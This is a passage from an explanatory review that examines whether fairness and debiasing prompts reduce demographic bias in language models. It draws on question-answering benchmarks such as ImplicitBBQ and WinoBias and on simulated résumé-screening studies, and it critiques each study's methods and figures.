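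In contrast, seven of the nine gender gaps in job recommendations grew, and Gemma's roughly tripled whichever instruction it received. These gaps had started small. Across the table, the instructions reduced 13 of the 15 gaps that started above 0.13, but only 2 of the 12 that started below it. Part of this may be chance, since unusually low scores tend to rise on a second measurement, but it still suggests that a fairness instruction can introduce differences where a model showed few before.

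When a prompt for news recommendations said "her" and named gender as the trait to be fair about, the models suggested many more stories about women's sports and achievements. The suggestions for "him" and "them" hardly changed. Rotar and colleagues think that naming gender explicitly made the models more sensitive to it. A more general request to reflect on bias produced the most balanced use of male and female words.

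A small gap in this study can also mean that a model's lists for every group differed equally from its lists for the neutral label, "this user". With age labels on the news task, the gaps were close to zero with or without an instruction, but only because the lists for every age group had almost nothing in common with the neutral ones. The table leaves those results out. The same problem arises when the gap between groups is zero but the decisions for all of them are far from the blinded decision.

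The prompt with the largest gain in fairness made Llama's job suggestions less accurate, by somewhere between 11% and 29%. The researchers measured accuracy by how closely the suggested jobs resembled the ones the person went on to apply for. Without an instruction, Llama averaged 0.41 across the age labels. When asked to reflect on bias, it scored 0.29 according to the column headings in the results table, but the paper's text implies that the headings are in the wrong order and that the score was 0.37. Gemma and Mistral lost little or no accuracy.

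The cues were also fairly strong. "Her" indicates a person's gender more directly than a name does, and "a senior citizen" comes close to stating an age. Some of the roles are relevant to the task, since a college student may well want different jobs from a working professional. The study shows that prompts can change how models respond to such cues, but an instruction may have less effect on subtler ones.

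### What a short description can test

A short template lets a researcher change one phrase and hold the rest constant, but Christian and Mazor found that in the original 70 scenarios the rest sometimes varied too, systematically with the person's demographics. For example, some versions of one medical scenario included the sentence "The patient is young for her age." A difference between groups could therefore reflect wording introduced by the model that wrote the scenarios.

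They also judged five of the 70 scenarios unusable. Tamkin and colleagues had shown only 29 of the 70 to human raters. In two of the five, which asked whether to block someone's calls and whether to suspend an account permanently, "yes" was the bad outcome for the person. Huijzer and Chen's version still includes both. Including them doesn't affect the size of the gaps within a scenario, but it makes their averages a less clear measure of which groups the models favour.

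The results for age are especially hard to interpret. Some versions of the scenarios describe a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher or a 100-year-old military applicant with "great potential". A model that rejects the 100-year-old is applying enlistment rules, so an instruction that removed the whole age penalty would make some decisions worse.

Templates that state a person's identity may also make a model's behaviour look better than it is when the model has to infer the identity. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models everyday moral dilemmas and either stated the race and gender of the people involved or hid them in a logic puzzle. The models nearly always solved the puzzles, but they sometimes changed the choice they had made without demographic information. Changes that were worse for the person were 4.4 percentage points more common with the puzzle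 than with stated identities, while changes in the person's favour were only 0.9 points more common.

Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models are fairer when a prompt resembles a fairness test. Their averages only partly support this, because men and white people also fared worse with the puzzles. The gap in how the models treated women and men barely changed, from 2.3 points with stated identities to 1.8 with puzzles. For the smaller open-weight models, most of the shift came from the effort of solving a puzzle, whatever its subject. They did not test any debiasing prompts, so their results can't show whether an instruction would work better in one condition than in the other.

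Most of the models given debiasing instructions in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. The descriptions were also short, and Tamkin and colleagues caution that longer documents, such as résumés and medical records, could change the results. A sentence about fairness may influence the model more at the end of a single paragraph than at the end of a long file with many other details.

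## Question-answering tests that state an identity or only hint at it

Huijzer and Chen's instructions worked slightly better on stated identities than on names, but the evidence was weak. Vedula and colleagues ran a larger comparison with their question-answering test, ImplicitBBQ. They tried three debiasing prompts on 11 models, both when the identity was stated and when it was only hinted at.

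### How a label becomes a hint

In one BBQ story, an old man talks to a much younger man in a park, and the question is who has trouble remembering things. The story doesn't include this information, so the right answer is "unknown". For the implicit version, Vedula and colleagues renamed the men Person A and Person B and added two sentences before the story, stating that Person A has wrinkles and Person B has smooth skin. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, answered "unknown" when the story described the men as old and much younger, but chose Person A when it had only the sentences about skin. It still chose Person A when the story added that he was helping Person B to remember something, which makes Person B the forgetful one.

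The cues came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday associations between concepts. The researchers dropped terms that named a group outright and turned the remaining 140 into sentences. They recruited 100 people from around the world to judge 124 sentences, and ten people in India to judge the 16 about caste, which few people elsewhere would recognise. The rejected cues included blue eyes as a sign that someone is white. The researchers combined the 60 cues that passed with 760 stories to produce about 8,000 questions whose text lacked the answer and about as many whose text contained it.

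Vedula and colleagues used students from a single undergraduate population as raters in an earlier version, which kept 64 cues. The average bias with implicit cues was almost the same in both versions, so the results don't depend much on who approved the cues. The unusual format can be ruled out as the cause because the open-weight models correctly answered at least 93% of the control questions, which used irrelevant facts such as the colour of someone's pen.

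### Bias before any debiasing prompt

The eight open-weight models ranged from about 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. When the text lacked the answer, their bias scores averaged 0.05 with explicit cues and 0.31 with implicit cues. They replied "unknown" 87% of the time with explicit cues but only 27% of the time with implicit ones. All eight were more biased with implicit cues. Larger models were no less biased, and with implicit cues Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score (0.39) and Mistral 7B had the lowest (0.23).

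Implicit bias was strongest for caste (0.60), followed by socioeconomic status (0.43), age (0.30), region (0.15) and religion (0.11). The paper describes gender as the least affected trait, but its overall average of 0.31 implies a score of about 0.24 for gender, higher than those for region and religion.

Almost all of this bias disappeared when the text contained the answer. The average score fell to 0.03 with implicit cues and −0.03 with explicit ones, and every open-weight model was at least 91% accurate. A hint about someone's identity therefore mattered most when the model had no other evidence. Job applications and loan files usually contain some evidence, but rarely enough to decide the outcome.

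The three closed models showed a much smaller difference between explicit and implicit cues. The researchers tested each model on a sample of only 600 questions.

| Model | Bias, explicit cues | Bias, implicit cues | "Unknown" replies, explicit | "Unknown" replies, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.02 | 0.10 | 98% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.06 | 0.03 | 97% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.09 | 89% | 42% |

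GPT-5-mini guessed on more than half of the questions with implicit cues, but its guesses went against the stereotype almost as often as they followed it. An employer might object to a model that guesses about people so often, even if its errors balance out.

### What the three prompts removed

The three prompts were the fairness instruction that allows "Unknown" as an answer, the request to think step by step, and a few-shot prompt with five questions from the dataset and their correct answers. The table shows average bias in the open-weight models when the text lacked the answer. The explicit scores under the three prompts are approximate because they come from the paper's published gaps and its results for each trait.

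| Prompt | Explicit cues | Implicit cues | Reduction in implicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing prompt | 0.05 | 0.31 | |
| Fairness instruction | 0.03 | 0.13 | 59% |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.04 | 0.13 | 57% |
| Few-shot | 0.02 | 0.06 | 79% |

Vedula and colleagues conclude that these prompts leave implicit bias largely unresolved and that developers need methods beyond prompting. That conclusion is harsh given a 79% reduction. The fairness instruction reduced implicit bias by 0.18 points and explicit bias by only about 0.02. But the remaining implicit bias, 0.13, was still more than twice the explicit bias measured without any debiasing prompt. Only the few-shot prompt reduced implicit bias to roughly the level of that explicit bias.

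The averages also hide large differences between models. The same fairness instruction reduced implicit bias by 90% in Qwen3-32B but only 38% in Llama 3.1 8B. Few-shot prompting was more consistent, with reductions ranging from 66% in Llama 3.3 70B to 99% in Phi-4-mini. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced Qwen3-32B's bias by 92% but slightly increased Phi-4-mini's, from 0.28 to 0.30.

Chain-of-thought prompting was also less effective than its average suggests. With implicit gender cues, seven of the eight open-weight models scored below zero, meaning that they guessed against the stereotype more often than with it. GPT-OSS-120B overcorrected, going from 0.32 to −0.17. These negative scores offset positive ones for other traits and so lower the average. Models that reasoned first also kept guessing, replying "unknown" to only 56% of the implicit questions, compared with 89% under few-shot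 prompting. For Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning even reduced the share of "unknown" replies to explicit questions, from 75% to about 61%.

Caste was the hardest trait to correct. Its score still averaged 0.23 under few-shot prompting, with Llama 3.3 70B scoring 0.56. The paper says this average is more than four times that of any other trait, but that is not true of age, which averaged about 0.09.

The fairness instruction worked much better on the closed models. Claude 4.5 Haiku's implicit caste bias fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell from 0.15 to 0.01. An instruction may be enough for someone using either model on questions like these.

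### Whether a stated identity is easier to correct

Explicit bias was already low without the prompts, so the overall averages can't show whether the prompts worked better on explicit or implicit cues. Caste offers a fairer test, because some models were strongly biased even when the text stated a person's caste. In the earlier version of the benchmark, explicit caste bias averaged 0.24 in the open-weight models, while no other trait averaged more than about 0.05 in either direction. The next table shows the two models with the highest explicit caste scores in the current paper.

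| Explicit caste bias | No debiasing prompt | Fairness instruction | Chain-of-thought | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

Few-shot prompting reduced explicit caste bias by 56% in Llama and 66% in GPT-OSS, and implicit caste bias by 62% across all eight open-weight models. Chain-of-thought prompting did not reduce explicit caste bias in Llama or GPT-OSS. The comparison is small and uses models with unusually high scores, but it provides no evidence that prompts work better when the text states the group. The explicit condition mostly shows that developers had removed most of the bias for other traits before anyone added a prompt.

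Differences in the wording of the prompts could also have affected the results. For implicit questions without a debiasing prompt, the researchers told the model to answer from "the provided background characteristics and context". For explicit questions, they mentioned only the context. A model that picked the person with wrinkles may therefore have been partly following instructions. None of the three debiasing prompts told the model to base its answer on the characteristics, so part of the improvement could come from dropping that phrase. The test with irrelevant facts doesn't rule this out, because the colour of a pen gives a model no reason to choose either person. The researchers could check by repeating the implicit questions without that phrase or any request for fairness.

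The five few-shot examples came from the same dataset as the test, so they may mainly have taught models that "Unknown" was often the right answer. The paper doesn't report how many of the five had that answer, and its accuracy figures can't show whether this happened because they leave out "unknown" replies. According to the paper's text, the examples accompanied the fairness instruction, but the printed prompt doesn't include that instruction.

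The few-shot examples taught Llama 3.3 70B to answer "unknown" to implicit questions about some traits, but this did not carry over to caste. The model gave that answer to at least 93% of the implicit questions about gender, region, religion and socioeconomic status, but to only 41% of those about caste. When it gave a different answer about caste, it followed the stereotype about 97% of the time.

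Part of the caste result may come from the phrase "is outcast", the only cue for Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest. In ordinary English, an outcast is anyone whom others have rejected, and a model could associate such a person with poverty or crime without having a caste stereotype. The explicit results show that several models do have caste stereotypes, but the word "outcast" could make the implicit bias look larger and harder to reduce than it is.

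### Overcorrection on region

Vedula and colleagues also report overcorrection without any debiasing prompt. When the text stated where people came from and contained the answer, Mistral 7B scored −0.64 for region and Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.50. With implicit cues, region scores were between 0.01 and 0.07. Vedula and colleagues conclude that an explicit label makes these models choose the person who doesn't fit the stereotype.

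Wrong choices alone are unlikely to explain the scores. A score of −0.50 means that 75% of the answers in which Llama chose someone went against the stereotype. If half of the correct answers fitted the stereotype, Llama must have got at least a quarter of these questions wrong. But its accuracy averaged 97% over the six traits, so even if it made no mistakes on the other five, it got only about a fifth of the region questions wrong. The rest of the effect could come from an uneven mix of questions, or from Llama replying "unknown" when the correct answer fitted the stereotype, since the score ignores those replies. Replying "unknown" in those cases would still be overcorrection, but milder than choosing the wrong person.

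### Logic puzzles in place of labels

Shafiei and colleagues replaced stated identities with logic puzzles but tested no debiasing prompts. Their results bear on the narrower question of whether a model that treats people fairly when their identity is stated becomes less fair when it has to infer the identity.

The researchers used 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher has seen a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students and must decide whether to report it. The model first chose an option without any demographic information. It then received descriptions of four people, either as labels or as a puzzle with clues such as "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian". The researchers asked it to assume that one of the four was the bully and choose again. If it had first chosen not to report the friend but now did, they counted a change against the person assumed to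 be the bully.

With the puzzles, decisions against people rose by 4.4 points, but some of the additional decisions could be good ones. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person had done something wrong, and the right choice did not benefit them.

The direction of the shift also varied. Shafiei and colleagues excluded one model that had mostly refused to answer. Of the other 13, three (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B) became more favourable on average with the puzzle. Women fared worse in 11 of the 13. Of the eight groups tested, only women showed a statistically significant pattern (p = 0.022), and it would not stay significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

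A puzzle is also a poor substitute for an implicit cue such as a name or a habit. The clues still contain the words "woman" and "Asian", and the model has to write down everyone's race and gender in its solution. This makes it obvious that race and gender are involved, even though it is harder to tell who belongs to which group.

In a control experiment, the researchers gave six models a puzzle about favourite numbers and letters. They signalled race and gender through first names, which are closer to the cues in a real file. The table gives scores for two of the larger models. Each score is the percentage of changes in people's favour minus the percentage against them, averaged over groups.

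| Model | Stated labels | Names, with an unrelated puzzle | Identity hidden in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.8 | −5.8 | −10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11.4 | +10.4 | +8.2 |

The evidence is weak for Shafiei and colleagues' claim that large models become less fair when the explicit label is removed, at least when a name replaces it. Scores fell by only one point in the version that used names instead of the label. In a separate variant with names, though, most models did shift in the same direction as with the puzzle.

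### Whether prompts break the link with a model's original bias

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested a wider range of debiasing prompts and found none that worked consistently across models. Their main test, WinoBias, uses sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, which is the demographic cue. In one example, a doctor asks a nurse how "her" day was, and the model has to say whom "her" refers to. The grammar settles the question in half of the sentences, while either person is possible in the rest. A second test used a short version of BBQ with explicit labels.

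For each of 40 occupations, the researchers compared how often a model chose it with a male pronoun and with a female one. If a model chose "carpenter" 80% of the time with "he" and 50% with "she", the bias for carpenters would be 30 percentage points. They averaged the absolute values of these differences. They also measured each model's original bias from how it continued the sentences without being given a task.

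The original and prompted biases correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The occupations that a model originally linked most strongly with men remained the most strongly linked with men when it answered questions. The next table shows how the debiasing prompts affected Llama 3 8B.

| Prompt | Average bias, in percentage points | Correlation with original bias |
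|---|---|---|
| No debiasing prompt | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Fairness instruction | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Self-debiasing by explanation | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Self-debiasing by a second prompt | 29.6 | 0.97 |
| Assigned role, then self-reflection | 28.6 | 0.96 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| Reversed stereotypes about "most" people | 9.3 | −0.47 |
| Reversed stereotypes about "all" people | 18.1 | −0.62 |

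In the last two prompts, the researchers told the model that most or all flutists are men and that most or all drummers are women. Irrelevant statements, such as "all people are alive", left the bias at about 28.9 points, so the reduction did not come from adding text alone. With a false claim about "all" people, however, the model overcorrected, getting 95% of the sentences that contradicted stereotypes right but only 80% of those that fitted them.

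Sivakumar and colleagues judge the prompts mainly by the correlation, which can make a useful prompt seem ineffective. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 22.0 points to 9.9 when it answered questions instead of continuing sentences, but the correlation was 0.94. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced Llama 3 8B's bias more than the ordinary prompts did, but the correlation stayed at 0.97 or higher. The size of the remaining bias matters more to the people the model judges. By that measure, the fairness instruction still did badly, reducing bias by only 7%.

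The most successful prompts worked better on some models than on others. With neutral placeholders, the correlation fell to 0.69 in Llama 3 8B but stayed at 0.88 in Llama 3 70B, 0.93 in Falcon and 0.95 in Mistral. Reversed stereotypes about "all" people produced a negative correlation in both Llama models and Mistral, but left Falcon's at 0.87. The paper suggests that models with better reasoning respond better to debiasing prompts. Four models are too few to establish this, and Llama 3 70B had the best reasoning score of the four but responded less to the placeholders than Llama 3 8B. On the short version of BBQ, the debiasing prompts also worked inconsistently across traits.

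Worked examples helped much less here than in ImplicitBBQ. Three examples, one of which had the answer "Unknown", reduced Llama 3 8B's bias in ambiguous sentences only from 48.7 to 45.9 points. The best result came from 100 examples whose answers contradicted stereotypes, with extra weight on the occupations that had shown the most bias, which lowered the average bias over all sentences from 27.8 to 15.1. So examples that teach a model to answer "unknown" in one test may do little in another, even when the cue to gender is as plain as "he" or "she".

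## Résumé screening

A résumé gives a model real evidence about an applicant and usually signals race and gender only through a name. In an early audit, *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) took 334 résumés for jobs in IT, teaching and construction and gave each one four names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, with matching pronouns. They asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude whether each résumé suited its job category. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly by race or gender, so there was almost no bias for a prompt to correct.

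*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites the study by Veldanda and colleagues as evidence that prompting is enough to mitigate race and gender bias. But the study's standard prompt asked only whether the résumé was appropriate for the category, with no instruction about fairness. The result suggests that these models had little bias on this task to begin with, or too little for the study to detect. With about 110 résumés per occupation, the study could easily have missed a gap of two or three percentage points.

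Explicit statements about other traits did make a large difference. Claude was less likely to accept women whose résumés mentioned pregnancy or a long maternity leave, and it favoured Democrats over Republicans. Many of these gaps exceeded 30 points. Veldanda and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to avoid the most obvious biases, on race and gender, and paid less attention to other biases.

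### Four instructions, with and without a company

Karvonen and Marks ran the most thorough test of debiasing prompts on résumés. They used about 110 IT résumés from the same collection, again signalling race and gender with names and pronouns, and asked seven models whether to interview each person, yes or no. In the simple setting, the prompt contained little besides the résumé and an instruction against bias. In the realistic setting, they added that the job was at Meta, listed its locations and included several hundred words from the company's careers page about its culture.

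The table shows how much more often each model answered yes for Black candidates than for White candidates with the same résumé, averaged over four instructions. The averages here and below come from Karvonen and Marks's published results for each instruction.

| Model | Race gap, simple setting (points) | Race gap, with company text (points) | Share accepted, simple setting | Share accepted, with company text |
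|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |

With the company text, every model favoured Black candidates. They all favoured women too, by between 0.3 points (Gemma-2) and 6.8 points (Mistral).

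None of the instructions prevented this. The next table shows the race gap that remained with the company text under each one.

| Instruction, in paraphrase | Average gap (points) | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal, and we don't want political bias either. | 7.7 | 1 to 14 |
| It is really important that demographics don't affect this decision in either direction, or we could face legal consequences. | 6.4 | 2 to 11 |
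| Check for hidden assumptions, and for requirements that could exclude protected groups without good reason. | 7.0 | 0 to 15 |
| Judge only evidence relevant to the job. Favouring a group, even with good intentions, replaces one bias with another. | 8.4 | 3 to 13 |

The second instruction comes from Tamkin and colleagues, whose prompts had worked very well on Claude 2, but it left a gap of 7 points on Claude 4 Sonnet. The fourth runs to three paragraphs and warns that a model might consistently favour one group despite good intentions. Models given this warning still favoured one group, and their average gap was the largest for any instruction. However, the differences between instructions were too small, given how much the models varied, to rank the instructions reliably. With the first instruction, GPT-4o had its smallest gap (1 point) and Mistral had one of its largest (14 points).

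### How much the instructions achieved

Karvonen and Marks conclude that instructions eliminate bias in the simple setting but fail in the realistic one. The large gaps that remained in the realistic setting support the claim of failure well. The claim that instructions eliminated bias in the simple setting is less certain, because every result they report includes one of the four instructions. Without a test that had no instruction, nobody can tell how much bias the instructions removed in either setting. The simple prompt may have produced no bias to begin with, as Veldanda and colleagues' results would suggest. With the company text, the instructions could have halved a much larger gap, had no effect or made the gap worse.

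The change in acceptance rates also exaggerates the difference in bias between the two settings. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting, which left little room for a gap between races, but only 40% with the company text. Its race gap grew sixfold in percentage points, but only roughly threefold in log-odds, which correct for the change in acceptance rate (from about 0.17 to 0.49). For Claude 4 Sonnet, the log-odds gap grew from about 0.09 to 0.41. So the company text increased the bias, but some was probably already present in the simple setting. An employer should therefore test an instruction at the acceptance rate it expects to use.

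### Reasoning first, and a stricter standard

Karvonen and Marks also had models write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering. With Meta's text, the average race gap was then close to zero in Gemini, about 2 points in Claude and about 4 in GPT-4o. GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates under all four instructions, so their description of the bias as eliminated is too strong for that model. Claude 4 Sonnet gave the direct answers and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the reasoning, so the comparison for Claude is between two different models. Gemini accepted 87% of candidates when it reasoned, up from 49%, so a small gap in points was to be expected.

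The improvement did not last when the models were given a more competitive job. They were told that more than 200 people had applied for ten interviews and that only candidates in roughly the top 10% should get one. The race gap rose to about 8 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 in Gemini and 5 in GPT-4o, even though the models still reasoned first and had the instructions.

The gap in percentage points understates the effect on GPT-4o, which had become very strict. When told to check for hidden assumptions, it accepted 6.3% of the men and 12.6% of the women. The gap is only 6.3 points, but a woman was twice as likely to get an interview as a man with the same résumé. The impact ratio is 0.5, well below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination. The figures for White and Black candidates under this instruction were the same.

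The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so it did not reveal any of this. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of anonymised résumés in Singapore, likewise found that asking 18 models for a rationale first did not consistently make them fairer and sometimes increased the disparities.

### A college as the only cue

Removing the name would not have solved the problem. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added one line saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or majority White (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities.

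They tested the four open-weight models with Meta's text and the same instructions. All four favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

| Model | Race gap from names (points) | Race gap from colleges (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 7.6 |

In three of the models, the gaps were a little smaller with colleges than with names. The college may have been a weaker signal of race, so the smaller gaps don't show that the instructions worked better on colleges.

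The college named on a résumé also signals things other than race. For example, a model might rate Howard's computer science courses on grounds that have nothing to do with race. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge this, but they found that the gap shrank when they altered the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using a different set of texts. This is good evidence that race accounts for much of the gap.

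They did not test the college cue in the simple setting, so it is unknown whether an instruction can reduce bias from this cue when there is no company text.

### Whether the cue or the context is at fault

The names and pronouns were the same in the simple setting, where the gaps were close to zero, so the type of cue can't explain why a gap appeared when the researchers added a page about Meta. The results therefore don't show that instructions fail on implicit cues. To find out whether stated identities would have been easier to correct, the researchers would have needed to write "Black" or "White" on the same résumés and repeat the experiment with the company text.

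Other research also suggests that instructions can reduce bias from implicit cues in résumés. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 ranked a candidate lower for having disability-related awards, and fairness instructions reduced this bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the Japanese study, tests a more specific instruction than any of Karvonen and Marks's four, telling the model to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

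Karvonen and Marks tested whether the effect of context came from the diversity language in Meta's text, which a model might treat as a hint about whom to hire. They deleted the section on accessibility and engagement, which included the phrase "people from all backgrounds" and a statement that the company needs as many different voices as it can get. When they retested the three commercial models, the bias in favour of Black and female candidates had hardly changed. It also appeared with text from Palantir, for a job in Texas.

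This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The shortened Meta text still included the principles "Give people a voice" and "Serve everyone". Palantir's text asks for people with a wide range of backgrounds and lived experiences. General Motors' text, which produced a similar bias in the open-weight models, has a paragraph headed "Be Inclusive". A better control would be a page of similar length about something unrelated to people, such as the company's products.

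Such a page would also test a simpler explanation, that the model loses track of the instruction in a long prompt. In Karvonen and Marks's template, the instruction comes before the job description and the résumé, so the company text put several hundred more words between the instruction and the model's answer. They don't report whether repeating the instruction at the end would have helped, but an employer could easily try it.

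### Names alone, and names with a stated gender

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, compared implicit and explicit cues more directly but did not test a debiasing prompt. He gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He then repeated each comparison with the names swapped. The experiment covered 70 professions and produced about 30,000 decisions.

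The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When Rozado added a line to each CV stating the candidate's gender, this rose to 58.9%. An unbiased model would choose women 50% of the time, so the names alone produced more than three quarters of the bias (6.9 of the 8.9 points). The 2-point increase is small, but too large to be chance with this many decisions.

This result fits better with the idea that a stated gender is a slightly clearer version of the signal already in the name. If the models corrected for explicit cues but not implicit ones, the opposite result would be expected. A few names, such as Jordan and Taylor, are used for both men and women, and the added line would have made the gender clear. Since the names stayed on the CVs, the experiment can't show how the models would respond to a stated gender alone.

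When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and gave each label equally often to the man's and the woman's CV, the preference for women disappeared. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were no less biased than the others.

The format of the question mattered more than the added line about gender. When the models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored higher by a negligible amount, and the difference was not significant in any single model. Employers could take this as a reason to have candidates scored one at a time, but doing so does not always prevent bias. The models Karvonen and Marks tested also judged candidates one at a time and still showed large gaps.

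When comparing candidates side by side, Rozado's models also chose whichever one came first 63.5% of the time, a stronger preference than the one for women. A fairness instruction about race or gender is unlikely to fix this, but an employer can deal with it by running each comparison in both orders.

### Race labels and the wording of the advert

The wording of a job advert can change how a model responds to an explicit demographic label. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open-weight models to act as recruiters and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidate's profile included a race and no other substantive information. Each of the 20 jobs had two adverts. One used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other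 used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", which can be code for excluding people.

| Stated race | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |

With the inclusive adverts, the models favoured every other group over White candidates by more than a point, a bias Kitahara and Yamaguchi call "prosocial overcorrection". With the "cultural fit" adverts, scores fell most for non-White groups, a bias they call a penalty.

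Even with the "cultural fit" adverts, White candidates had the lowest average score. The exclusionary wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had given other groups, or that the models would have given them anyway. Only Mistral clearly scored the other groups lower than White candidates, by 1.27 points.

The pattern for gender was similar but smaller. Women scored 0.13 points below men when job adverts were full of words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 0.42 points above them when adverts were about cooperation and support. The two sets of adverts also had different job titles, but the difference for women persisted when the researchers showed only the descriptions.

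These results suggest that a fixed fairness instruction may be risky. Inclusive adverts already contain phrases such as "equal employment opportunity" and "bias-aware evaluation", which closely resemble a debiasing prompt, so an employer who adds a fairness instruction may be repeating the same message. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested no debiasing prompts, so it is unknown whether this would increase the overcorrection.

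Kitahara and Yamaguchi's result appears to conflict with that of Karvonen and Marks, who found that deleting diversity language made little difference, but the experiments are very different. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and were given almost no information except the candidate's race and the advert. They acknowledge that the wording would probably matter less with a full résumé. They also asked whether a job suited a person, which isn't quite the same as asking whether the person deserves an interview.

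### A bias that changed direction

Most of these models favoured women and Black candidates. Bertrand and Mullainathan found the opposite racial preference among human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, show that not every model leans this way. They tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026, using about 6,000 real American job postings and invented candidates. For each posting, they created four pairs of candidates, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The prompt asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a first phone interview and gave no instruction about bias.

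GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted résumés with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. This gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points found in a recent field experiment on large American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference.

The gender gap changed in the same way. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models with results for gender favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable race gap.

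Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text. This is plausible, but one model from 2023 can't represent a whole generation. Claude 2, another 2023 model, already favoured Black applicants in Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios. The difference may depend as much on the developer as on the year.

An instruction that suits one model can harm applicants when the employer switches to another. Suppose that with GPT-3.5-turbo, a reminder to give Black applicants a fair chance raised their acceptance rate by 2.1 points and closed the gap. If the reminder had the same effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which already favoured Black names by 3.0 points, the gap would grow to 5.1 points. An instruction that forbids favouritism in both directions avoids this mistake, but two of Karvonen and Marks's four instructions forbade it in both directions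 and large gaps remained.

The flip rates were higher than these small gaps suggest. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate was about 15%, five times its race gap, so its decisions probably often depended on something about the particular names other than race.

Like the prompts in Karvonen and Marks's realistic setting, Gao and colleagues' prompts named the company and its location, but no race gap exceeded about 3 points. The name and location alone are therefore probably not enough to create a gap of 12 points, and the long text about the company's culture is a more likely cause. This inference is tentative because the studies used mostly different models and very different candidate profiles.

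### No test in live hiring

No field test of a debiasing prompt in live hiring appears to have been published. All the evidence on résumés comes from simulations, and each leaves out something important. Karvonen and Marks used real résumés but usually gave the models no detailed job description. Rozado used only CVs and job descriptions written by language models. Gao and colleagues used real postings but invented the candidates. None of the studies followed applicants through to an interview or a job.

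At a real company, a recruiter might overrule the model, but that may not remove the bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI recommendations that favoured some races. The participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. This experiment was also a simulation, and recruiters who have to answer for their choices may behave differently.

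The lack of field evidence matters because employers already widely use automated screening. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

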